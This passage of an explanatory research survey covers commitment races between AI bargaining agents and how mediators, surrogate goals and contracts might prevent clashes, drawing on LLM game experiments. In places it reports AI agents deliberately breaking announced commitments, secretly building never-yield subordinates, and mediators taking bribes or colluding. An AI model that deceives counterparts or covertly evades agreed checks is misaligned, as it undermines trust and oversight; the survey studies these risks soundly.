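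The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as making the model give weight to burned money when nobody was making a threat. But the models only had to choose whether to give in, and the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. A mediator could help by inspecting Bob's agent and vouching for it, so Bob wouldn't have to show Alice all of its code.

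Surrogate goals don't entirely remove the incentive to demand more. Bob's agent still treats the surrogate threat as serious, but Bob knows it can't hurt him, so he may build a tougher agent. To avoid this, he could install the surrogate goal first and leave all later bargaining decisions to the agent. He may no longer be able to do this if he has already bound the agent to a demand.

### Selling the loss to an outsider

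Agents can also keep their fear of a clash by playing a token game. Each writes down a move, such as "lock in" or "wait", and they reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the agents have promised in advance how they will act after each combination. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises, along with promises never to take certain actions. Anyone who observes what the agents do can detect a broken promise, so the agents don't need to read each other's programs.

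The token game should give the agents the same incentives as the original game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 in a crash. If only one driver dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each driver gets −2 in a crash. The drivers achieve most of these gains through side payments and an extra action that one of them would never choose in the original game. In both games, a driver is indifferent between daring and swerving when the other dares one time in six, so the token game gives neither driver a reason to become more aggressive.

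This method can't improve the 70–30 game. Three of the four outcomes already use the whole 100, so one agent could gain there only if the other lost. The payoffs of 30, 50 and 70 must therefore stay the same, and any even rescaling that leaves them unchanged also leaves the payoffs from a clash at 0.

The agents could instead sell an outsider a claim to the 100 that a clash would otherwise destroy. They promise that if both write "lock in", all 100 will go to the holder of a security. In every other case, the holder gets nothing and the agents are paid as usual. They sell the security beforehand and split the price equally. A clash is still as bad for them as before, and they receive the price whatever they choose, so they have no reason to demand more. If they clash 16% of the time, the security is worth 16 on average. A buyer who pays that much adds 8 to each agent's expected payoff, raising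 it from 42 to 50.

The buyer profits from a clash, so the scheme works only if the buyer can't provoke one. Seeing the price must also not change what the agents expect of each other. A mediator could keep the buyer away from the agents, hold the 100, and keep the price secret until the agents have made their choices.

The scheme also requires that the agents make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. And if one agent has already visibly committed to demanding 70, there will be no clash to insure against, so the security is worthless.

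## Experiments with AI agents that can use a mediator

A mediator can help only if agents understand its rule and respond to it sensibly. The most thorough evidence on whether language models do so comes from CoopEval, the set of tests that supplied the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier. According to Tewolde and colleagues, nobody had previously tested language models with a mediator that could act for them. Most of the models used the mediator well, but none of the games included a commitment race.

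### Six models and four dilemmas

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. They told each model to maximize its own points. They labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on and never named the game, which made it harder for a model to recite a textbook answer.

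Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three games:

- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting drives both to 2, although both could have had 5.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
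- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

When a mediator was available, play had three stages:

1. Each model designed a mediator by stating which action it would take for one delegator, for two, and so on.
2. The models voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties.
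3. Knowing the winning rule, the models chose simultaneously whether to delegate or act directly. Each gave a probability for every option, and a computer made the draw.

In other trials, the models proposed and voted on contracts instead. A contract specified what a player would pay the others, or receive from them, for taking each action. It took effect only if everyone signed. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and collected over 50,000 decisions.

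### How well mediators worked

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the rows for single games show their reported payoffs converted to the same scale.

| | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
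| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, while two kinds of reputation system raised it to only 0.32 and 0.23. Mediation did better than all three without relying on future interactions to reward or punish agents, which is encouraging for agents that meet only once.

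Nearly all of the lead that contracts have over mediators comes from the public goods game, the only game with three players. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the lead to GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to the mediator. A group of three is more likely than a pair to include at least one of these models. If every combination of models is equally common, 70% of groups of three do, compared with 56% of pairs. The models accepted contracts more reliably than they delegated, and a contract that has taken effect can make cooperating the better choice whatever the other players do.

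Contracts can also shift gains from one player to another. The non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received under full cooperation. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

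The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of their proposals made joint delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's designs were among those likely to fail. One good proposal was often enough, because the models could vote for it. In most of the games, at least one mediator won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

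### Why GPT-4o did badly

With a mediator available, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen scored 0.58, and GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes correctly identified delegating as its best choice but still spread its probabilities over several actions to "stay unpredictable".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that doesn't delegate reliably mostly hurts itself. Suppose an agent picks at random among cooperating, defecting and delegating, while its partner always delegates to a mediator that defects when only one agent delegates. The first agent gets 0 if it cooperates, 1 if it defects and 2 if it delegates, for an average of 1. Its partner gets 3, 1 and 2 in those cases, for an average of 2, the same as with a partner that always delegates. Claude averaged 2.08 in this game, which is possible only if its partners sometimes cooperated without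 delegating.

An erratic partner would be more dangerous in the 70–30 game, which again serves only as an illustration. If it chose at random among waiting, locking in and delegating, it would lock in a third of the time, and each time it would clash with an agent that had delegated to the punishing mediator. Randomising is sometimes useful in this game, however, so a model would have to recognize when it is.

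### What happens under selection

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. All six models began with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps each model's share grew or shrank with its payoff. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models disappeared. With mediation, it rose from 0.70 to 1.00. Models that reliably delegated to the mediator earned more and became more common, so fewer partners were erratic.

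The simulation could only change how common the six models were, so it could not produce a new model that looked for ways around the mediator. The result may also depend on the game. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is always safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the 70–30 game with a punishing mediator, it is worse than waiting when more than 40% of the agents one meets lock in directly. If more than 40% did so at the start, selection would at first favour agents that wait and accept 30.

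### Training a mediator that agents want to join

The models in CoopEval had to write the mediator's rule themselves. In 2023, before anyone had tried this with language models, Ivanov and colleagues let a mediator learn its rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. At the same time, each agent learned, for its own benefit, whether to join.

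The paper's simplest mediator, called naive, tries to maximise the total payoff of the agents that have joined. This was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents learned to join about 96% of the time. It failed in a public goods game with three agents, where each agent can contribute 1 to a pot that is doubled and shared equally among all three. The naive mediator contributes for its members whenever at least two have joined. If only two join, each gains 1/3 and the third agent gains 4/3. The third agent would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

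Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two conditions. An agent that joins must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent outside must do no better than it would by joining. To meet them, the mediator chooses its action for agent i so as to maximise

members' total payoff + λᵢ × (i's own payoff) − the sum of μⱼ × (payoff of each outsider j)

Training raises λᵢ while agent i would be better off outside, and μⱼ while outsider j would be worse off joining. In the three-agent game, when two agents have joined, the best constrained mediator contributes on their behalf only 75% of the time. The outsider then gains 1 on average, so it no longer benefits from staying out. The trained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward was 0.01 without a mediator, 0.65 with the naive one and 0.89 with the constrained one. With ten agents, the naive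 mediator achieved almost nothing and the constrained one reached 0.83.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make the division equal. In another game, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice its own payoff so that the first gets 5. The naive mediator always chose the sacrifice, so the second agent refused to join. The rule with the highest total payoff that both agents will accept alternates evenly between cooperation and sacrifice. It gives the first agent an average of 3.5 and the second 1, which is no more than the second would get without a mediator. The trained mediator chose cooperation slightly more than half the time, giving the agents about 3.2 and 1.2.

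The mediator was more effective when joining bound the agents for longer. In a two-round game, cooperation in the first round lowered one agent's payoff by 1, and cooperation in the second raised it by 2. That agent joined in the first round only 1% of the time when the agents could decide again before each round, but 99% of the time when joining covered both rounds.

According to Ivanov and colleagues, two-agent games always meet the condition on outsiders, because a mediator acting for one agent never does anything that benefits the other. This claim holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the 70–30 game, where a mediator that does its best for a lone delegator yields to an aggressor. Training would have to teach the mediator to retaliate, even though retaliating hurts the agent it acts for.

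### Choosing which agent to send

An owner's choice of agent before bargaining can itself be a form of commitment, because a model's habits affect what it demands. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* applies mediation to this choice. It uses data from GLEE, a collection of economic games between language models, in which two agents take turns making offers. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models, and the data include the average payoff for every pair of models.

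In the only equilibrium, Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for payoffs of about 0.047 and 0.026. Alice makes the first offer, but the two use different models, so her larger payoff says little about the value of going first. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated what two kinds of mediator would achieve:

- A platform that allowed only Gemini models, except for one outdated version, would raise the total payoff by about 11%. If it also allowed the outdated version, there would be a second equilibrium, with a lower total than if the owners had been free to choose any model.
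- A platform that recommended pairs of models, and gave out vouchers when both owners followed the advice, would raise the total by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original total.

These figures come from solving the game, and no owners responded to a mediator. Even so, they show that a mediator could have some of its effect before any bargaining begins. Once an owner had chosen an agent, neither mediator would stop that agent from locking in a demand.

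### Rewards for being first

AI agents can gain from speed even when nobody makes an irrevocable commitment. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market that Microsoft built to study trade between AI agents. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with agents acting for businesses, and pay for the offers they accept. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The researchers estimate that this gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

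The cause differs from the one in the 70–30 game, since a customer's agent in the market could have compared more offers instead of accepting the first. A platform might therefore fix much of the problem by collecting proposals until a deadline and showing them all together. If it doesn't, businesses have reason to build agents that answer quickly, even if their offers are worse.

An agent may also gain from a commitment it never intended to keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models play six games for ten rounds each. Each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which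 produced gaps in their payoffs from the first round.

In the 70–30 game, a model that believed every announcement would accept 30 from a partner that merely claimed to have made a binding commitment. A mediator could protect it by confirming which commitments are real. Without this confirmation, two models that understood announcements differently might clash by mistake, even if each behaved sensibly by its own standards.

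### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies lets an agent bind itself before the mediator is available. In CoopEval, the models settle on a mediator and then all choose at once. In the experiments by Ivanov and colleagues, agents also decide simultaneously whether to join. The results therefore can't show whether a mediator would deter agents from binding themselves first when they have the chance.

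CoopEval's payoffs also give agents little reason to race. In three of its four games, a player gains nothing by visibly fixing its action before the others choose. The exception is the trust game, where the second player would gain by binding itself to share. The first player would then invest and also gain, so the two would have no conflict over who commits first.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses payoffs closer to those of a commitment race. Its games include Chicken, a version of Chicken with a worse payoff for crashing, and a game in which two players demand shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. But the players move simultaneously, so speed gives them no advantage, and they have no mediator.

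Even the more severe crash only changes how many points a model is told it will lose. Experiments that use only points can't show whether models would be more cautious if a clash destroyed something of value, or would follow their owners' instructions more rigidly.

### A direct test

An experiment could combine these missing elements fairly cheaply. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes games in which each agent may make a commitment before acting. A test of the remedy could add a clock to the commitment stage. For example, two models might have ten turns, starting with 82 points to share. The total would grow by 2 each turn, up to 100, until one of them committed. This growth would represent what agents learn by waiting.

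An agent that locked in would claim 70% of the current amount, and its partner would find out on the next turn. If both locked in, neither would get anything. An agent would get about 57 if it alone locked in on the first turn, compared with 50 if both waited until the end. Each would therefore be tempted to lock in early, although this would leave less to share.

Trials could run with no punishing mediator, with one open from the first turn, or with one open only from the fifth. In half of the trials, one agent would act a turn before the other. The theory predicts that a mediator open from the start can support an equal split between agents that start together. It should help much less if it opens late or one agent has a head start. If the models waited even in those conditions, that would suggest they are less inclined to race than the theory assumes.

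The researchers would record when the first agent locked in, how often the agents clashed, how much was left to share and how much the slower agent received. If the true clash rates were 16% without a mediator and 8% with one, the researchers would need about 260 independent encounters in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They should also ask each model beforehand what it would get in several example cases, because otherwise they could mistake confusion about the rules for a decision to race.

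Further trials could replace the points with computing time that the agents need for a later task. They could also replace the punishing mediator with one that yields to aggressors, or one that keeps the agents' commitments sealed until the last turn. Comparing the mediators would show whether any improvement comes from the threat of punishment, from hiding the demands, or from giving the agents a deadline.

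## Why an agent might refuse the mediator

The agents in these experiments could not bind themselves before the mediator opened, so they gave up little by using it. An agent in a real race would be giving up its chance of winning. It might also worry about what the other side will conclude if it joins, distrust whoever runs the mediator, or have bound itself already. (The calculations with the 70–30 game are again illustrations.)

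### An agent that expects to win

A much faster agent will refuse an equal split but may accept a larger share. Suppose the agent that locks in first gets 70 and the other gets 30, but 10% of races end in a clash that leaves both with nothing. If A locks in first in 80% of the remaining races, racing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30) = 55.8 to A and 34.2 to B. A would therefore refuse a 50–50 split, but both would gain from a 60–40 split. The same applies to the promise to wait that binds only if both agents sign.

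More generally, let k be the chance of a clash and w the share of the other races that A wins. A should refuse an equal split when

(1 − k)(30 + 40w) > 50

An agent that wins 80% of the races that don't end in a clash should still accept half from the mediator if the chance of a clash is above 19%. It should also count against racing whatever it loses by committing before it has had time to think.

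An unequal split doesn't help if each agent believes it would win 80% of the time, since no division of 100 can give both of them the 55.8 they expect from racing. Records of earlier races might correct one agent's estimate, but an agent that wants a larger share has reason to exaggerate its speed.

### The penalty for looking first

An agent with no advantage in speed may still refuse a mediator, because using one can suggest that it is ready to settle. DiGiovanni's post *Taboo “equilibrium”* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) makes a similar argument about a trusted server where Alice has registered her bargaining program. Bob can read her program before he chooses his own, and pick a demand that fits hers. Alice foresees this and adds a clause that demands more from anyone who read her program first. She reasons that Bob probably read it in order to adapt to her demand, and that an agent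 that adapts will probably give way.

Suppose Alice demands 70 from anyone who looked, and may demand less from others. Bob gets 30 if he looks. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 when their demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. He should therefore not look if he thinks his demand has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. Alice could do the same without a program that can tell whether he looked, by watching the server herself and locking in a high demand as soon as he looks.

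Bob may find that probability very hard to estimate. As DiGiovanni points out, Alice based her past choices on what she then believed about other agents, and those beliefs have probably changed. Her earlier bargains may also have involved lower stakes, or taken place where somebody could enforce the rules. Bob could ask what he would do in her place, but this helps only if she reasons much as he does. DiGiovanni argues that each agent has a reason not to learn what it would need to know to avoid a clash. He doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk them.

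The penalty depends on why agents look. If Alice can get 50 from any agent that looks, she should demand 70 only if she expects more than five in seven of them to give way. Bob could therefore bind himself to accept no less than 50 and then look. If Alice knows about his minimum, she gains nothing by asking him for more than half. If she can't tell which agents have set a minimum, she still does better to demand 50 than 70 as long as more than two in seven have set one. Bob still takes a risk, because he sets his minimum before he looks and will clash with Alice if she demands 55 from everybody.

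### Programs that lower their demands

Bob could also let his program adapt for him. It might demand 50, and settle for 30 if 50 would clash with Alice's demand. But Alice can write a program that demands 70 whenever it faces a program like this, which again leaves Bob with 30. If he expects this, he may prefer a program that never backs down.

An agent can have the same worry about any procedure that makes conflicts less severe. An earlier post by DiGiovanni, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes a hypothetical bargain between Friendly, an AI that shares human values, and Clippy, one that doesn't. They could agree to a procedure in which each side keeps giving up a little more until their offers meet. Clippy opts out because it is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, doesn't mind a fight very much, and expects Friendly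 to demand more once both know that they will avoid the worst kind of fight.

Friendly could promise to demand no more from Clippy if Clippy joins than if Clippy refuses. But Clippy may find that promise as hard to check as other claims about what an agent would have demanded. The promise also depends on what Friendly would infer from a refusal.

Renegotiation programs avoid part of this problem. Suppose Bob's program normally demands 50. After a clash, it renegotiates only if Alice's program would have made the same demand against a version of Bob's program that never renegotiates. If Alice's program demands 60 from programs that never renegotiate and 70 from those that do, Bob's program sticks to 50, and Alice gains nothing from the higher demand.

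A mediator could make a similar check by collecting two binding demands from each agent, one to use if the other agent joins and one to use if it refuses. The mediator would soften a clash only if neither agent had demanded more from a partner that joins than from one that refuses. Alice could pass this check by raising both demands, but she would then also demand more from agents that refuse to join, and those agents may never back down.

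DiGiovanni himself warns against taking the argument too far. He considers an agent that ignores every offer to soften conflict because responding would mean "moving second". That reason isn't sufficient without an explanation of why the other side would demand more after learning that the agent responds to such offers. If the mediator always splits the 100 equally between its members, Bob's joining doesn't let Alice demand more from him. This penalty for joining is a greater danger when the mediator carries out demands that the agents set for themselves.

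### Hiding who has joined

The mediator could try to remove the signal by keeping its membership secret, so that Alice couldn't react to the news that Bob had joined. But if the mediator uses her sealed demand only when both have joined, she can still demand more from Bob if he joins, by sealing a demand for 70 and asking for 50 outside the mediator. Secrecy helps only if the same demand binds her whether or not Bob joins.

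Even secret membership protects members only while many other agents stay out. Suppose a share s of agents join and give way to any demand up to 70, while the rest demand 50 and never back down. If Alice can see who has joined, she demands 70 from members and 50 from everyone else. If she can't, demanding 70 gets her 70 from members and nothing from the rest, an average of 70 × s, while demanding 50 always gets her 50. She therefore demands 50 as long as s is below 5/7, or about 71%.

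Once more agents than that have joined, Alice can assume that Bob is a member and demand 70. So secrecy could help a new mediator attract its first members, but it would stop protecting them if nearly everyone joined. Members would then need another protection, such as a fixed division or a minimum share they can insist on.

### What a refusal reveals

Agents also learn something when one of them refuses. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for a European research project on refused agreements compares this to a couple who discuss marriage and fail to agree. Both are as free as before, but each now knows more about the other, so they can't go back to how things were.

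Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, give an example in which two firms consider forming a cartel. Both know that Firm 1's unit cost is 0.7. Firm 2's is either 0.65 or 1, with equal probability, and only Firm 2 knows which. The price is 1 minus the firms' total output, so Firm 2 can't compete if its cost is 1. Under the proposed agreement, Firm 2 is the only producer and pays Firm 1 what Firm 1 would have earned by competing against a low-cost rival. If either firm vetoes the agreement, they compete. Firm 2 accepts only if its cost is low, so its answer reveals its cost.

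If the firms competed without this information, Firm 1 would expect a profit of about 0.01475. With the agreement on offer, it expects about 0.01472, roughly 0.2% less, yet it accepts. Refusing wouldn't get it the higher profit, because it would still see Firm 2's answer, and a low-cost Firm 2 produces more when Firm 1 knows its cost is low. Celik and Peters find a loss of about 0.4% when a high-cost Firm 2 accepts one time in four and so reveals less. Because these losses are small, the example is better evidence that the effect exists than that it matters much in practice.

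Unlike the punishing mediator, this mediator can't tell a firm to act against its own interest after a refusal. It affects Firm 1's alternative to accepting only through what the firms learn about each other. A mediator has therefore not necessarily failed if some agents refuse it, since their refusals may be part of why others accept.

In the 70–30 game, refusals can also encourage bluffing. Suppose A is equally likely to be evenly matched with B or very fast, winning 95% of the races that don't end in a clash, and only A knows which. The chance of a clash is still 10%, and the mediator offers an equal split. An evenly matched A expects 45 from racing and so accepts, while a very fast A expects 61.2 and refuses.

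B can therefore take a refusal as a sign that A is very fast. Racing against such an agent is worth 28.8 to B, less than the 30 it would get by waiting. If B waits, A gets 70 without a race. But then an evenly matched A can also refuse, hoping that B mistakes it for a very fast one. In equilibrium, 8% of evenly matched agents bluff this way, and B waits after one refusal in five.

*Self-rejecting mechanisms* (Correia-da-Silva, 2020) proposes a mediator that could discourage such bluffs. The mediator itself rejects an agreement with a small probability, and nobody can tell this apart from a refusal by one of the agents. The probability depends on what the agents have reported about themselves, which lets the mediator influence what they believe after an agreement fails.

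In the example, the mediator might cancel one agreement in ten. When an agreement failed, B would then be less sure that A was fast. B would do slightly better to race than to wait, so an evenly matched A would no longer gain by bluffing. But very fast agents would still refuse the equal split, and every cancellation would force two willing agents into a race.

### Refusals in larger groups

With more than two agents, one may stay out because it expects the others to solve the problem without it. The Coase theorem holds that people who can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson object that people must also be free not to take part. In their two-stage model, everyone first decides independently whether to participate, and then only the participants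 bargain with one another. In a simple model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient equilibrium.

A mediator can be a public good. Suppose a mediator costs 80 to set up and would benefit each of three agents by 50, regardless of who paid. The agents who attend a planning meeting set it up and split the cost if doing so is worthwhile for them. If all three attend, each gains about 23 after paying its share. If only two attend, they gain 10 each and the absentee gains 50. When no agent knows who else will come, each attends with probability 3/7 in the symmetric equilibrium. The two or more attendees needed to set up the mediator turn up only 39% of the time.

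Charging for access may not solve the problem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which a group can keep outsiders from using a good, but the only equilibrium is still inefficient. In these examples, some agents gain by staying away while the others decide what to provide, then negotiating access later.

In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, the same economists found that with only two players, every consistent equilibrium of their contracting game is efficient, even if participation is voluntary. With more than two, all such equilibria are inefficient in some cases. The two-player result does not guarantee a fair outcome, however, because in the 70–30 game it is also efficient for one agent to lock in while the other gives way.

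Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, found that groups in the laboratory fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's model predicts, particularly when there were more players. Letting participants talk beforehand made little difference. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, got results closer to the pessimistic theory. Few players joined a coalition when its rules required members to take full account of their effects on one another. This suggests that a demanding mediator may attract few members even if it would work very well if everyone joined.

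Dixit and Olson's own remedy is a form of coercion. If the agents belong to rival governments, there may be nobody who can apply it.

### Distrust of the mediator

An agent must also consider that the mediator might be biased, leak what it learns, or work for the other side. Suppose the agent would get 30 from a mediator that the other side controls, and that 10% of races end in a clash, as before. How much doubt the agent should tolerate depends on what it could get by racing.

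| Agent | Expected from racing | Offered by the mediator | Highest acceptable chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, winning 80% | 55.8 | 60 | 14% |
| Evenly matched | 45 | 50 | 25% |
| Slower, winning 20% | 34.2 | 40 | 58% |

The faster agent has more to lose from a dishonest mediator, so it is the first to leave when the mediator's honesty is in doubt. A mediator could offer it more than 60 to compensate for that risk, but the slower agent would then get less.

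Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator that vouches for how an agent works can take a bribe to lie about it with little risk, because no single agent has the evidence to prove the fraud. Concern for its reputation may not keep the mediator honest, and they cite antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning. They add that agents could take turns as mediator, but some might collude. Checking identities would be a weak safeguard, since one AI agent can easily pose as many.

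Ideally, the mediator could prove that it had followed its rule. When Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023, cryptographers could produce such proofs for neural networks about as large as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but running the network took 10 to 20 times as long. A mediator that only opens sealed demands, or always divides the 100 equally, would be much easier to check than one that uses a language model to judge what is fair. Agents may therefore prefer a crude rule they can verify to a more sensitive one they have to trust.

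The alternative is to monitor the mediator and penalise it for cheating. Sun and colleagues note that this works poorly when a single violation can bring a very large gain, and mention an incident in which someone exploited a commitment system and caused a $20 million loss. A one-off bargain between powerful AI agents could create the same problem, because a mediator might gain more from one betrayal than any penalty could take back.

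### Committing somewhere else

An agent that trusts the mediator may still have a more profitable way to commit. As with the Boomerang protocol, A will bind itself elsewhere if it can do so before B joins, unless it would lose more than the 20 it gains by doing so. Making the mediator free to use doesn't change this comparison by much, because A wants the larger share.

The members could agree not to make outside commitments, but none of them can easily prove that it has kept the agreement. An agent might secretly sign a contract or build a subordinate with instructions never to yield, then reveal it when the bargaining begins. The agreement is useful only if the other members won't give way when they discover such a commitment.

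B could instead close every channel except the mediator, as agents can in DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining. If A thinks that more than two in seven agents have done this and will insist on half, A does better by joining.

This works only if A knows about it before committing. B will also be tempted to reopen a channel, because if it suspects that A has locked in anyway, checking could raise its payoff from 0 to 30. And if A expects B to check, A has a reason to lock in after all.

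### Agents the mediator can't reach

Some agents will already have made binding commitments when the mediator appears. An agent committed to accepting no less than 70 must refuse an equal split, however well the mediator works. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly worries that earlier commitments by AI systems or their overseers might rule out safe Pareto improvements.

An agent that must commit early could include an exception for a mediator that doesn't exist yet. For example, A might demand 70 unless both agents later join a mediator that gives A at least 60. B would use the exception because it would get 40 instead of 30. A gives up 10 whenever B would have accepted the original demand, but gains 60 whenever they would have clashed. If such a mediator is sure to appear, the exception is worth including when A thinks the chance of a clash is above one in seven. It is worth less if the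 mediator may never appear, or if B takes the exception as a sign that A would settle for even less.

A mediator can't help agents that have no contact with each other. If Kokotajlo is right about acausal bargaining, the commitment race may be worst between such agents. Each could work out what a fair mediator would have decided and act on it, but neither could check that the other had done the same.

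This would work if both agents reasoned in almost the same way, because each could then expect the other to reach the same answer. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will reason so similarly. Two agents might accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the bargain differently, or disagree about which facts about their opponents matter. They may also have different evidence when they commit, and they can't compare it without contact.

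## Races over which mediator to use and under which rule

Agents that would all rather use a mediator than race may still want different mediators, or different rules. Each can then try to settle the matter by committing first. A commitment race over whether to use a mediator, which one, or under which rule is a meta-level race. An agent that visibly binds itself to join only a mediator that gives it 60 has done much the same as one that locks in a demand for 60. (The calculations below are again illustrations.)

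Agents can race over several of a mediator's terms:

- whether to join at all, by staying out until they get a concession
- which mediator to use, if there is more than one
- the division rule, which turns the agents' situation or demands into shares
- the starting point for bargaining, meaning what each agent gets if talks fail
- the deadline, since an agent that thinks faster does better if the others have little time

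### Two fair rules with different answers

Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing power, and B can use at most 50 of them. If talks fail, neither gets anything.

The Nash rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains, which here is x × y. The largest possible product is 50 × 50, so each agent gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, and the largest fraction both can have is two-thirds, so A gets about 66.7 and B about 33.3.

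Both rules have reasonable defenses. B can argue that its limit only rules out divisions that give B more than half, which nobody was proposing. Without the limit, both rules would give 50–50, and B sees no reason why removing irrelevant options should reduce its share. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reply that the Nash rule sometimes leaves an agent worse off when new options become available. Suppose the agents find a more efficient way to share the computers, which makes 90 for A and 40 for B possible, along with lotteries between this and the old divisions. The Nash rule would then pick 90–40, so B would lose 10 even though the discovery only added options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give both agents more than it did before, about 83.3 for A and 41.7 for B.

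*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule among those under which no agent loses when outcomes improve. In fact, the rule protects only the agent whose own prospects have improved. If B's limit disappeared, A's share would fall from 66.7 to 50.

If each agent binds itself to the rule that favours it, A claims 66.7 and B claims 50. The claims add up to 116.7, so the agents clash and get nothing, even though each claimed only what a well-known theory of fairness would give it.

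*The Commitment Races problem* uses these two rules in its story of AI systems that go to war over different ideas of what is unfair. One system punishes any demand above the Nash solution, and the other punishes any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They might deal with each other peacefully for a long time before the war, because the two rules agree whenever the agents are in identical positions. They would fight over the computing power only if each held the rule that gave it the larger share. If A believed in the Nash rule and B in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would claim 50 and 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. The danger is greatest when agents choose their principles based on what they will gain.

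Agents that agree on a rule can still compete over the starting point, which is what each would get if talks failed. If A first guarantees itself 20 if talks fail, the Nash rule gives it 60 instead of 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 69.2 instead of 66.7. Under the Nash rule, A gains just as much by binding itself to a threat that would cost B 20 if talks failed. Announcing either rule may therefore set off a race to secure better alternatives or make threats. The mediator could declare that every bargain starts from 0–0, but an agent that really has a good alternative might then refuse to join.

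### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different rules. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing if their choices differ. If they both choose the first option, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If they both choose the second, each gets 2. The first option has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off agent. In another game, the agents move around a grid collecting coins, and the most productive way to collect them benefits one agent more than the other.

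Agents trained separately on the same idea of fairness did slightly worse together than agents trained with each other, and agents with different ideas of fairness did much worse. In the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to even out the rewards for cheating and punished it, much like the AI systems in the story.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule from its own, the agent picked again from its set, and it punished only behaviour that fitted no rule in the set. Cooperation improved considerably, and in the game with two options it failed only when the agents' sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepted both rules followed whichever one its stubborn partner insisted on. Developers therefore have some reason to make their agent the stubborn one, and to let others know this early. The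 experiment used very simple games in which agents knew each other's rewards, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it would be.

### Choosing a procedure instead of a rule

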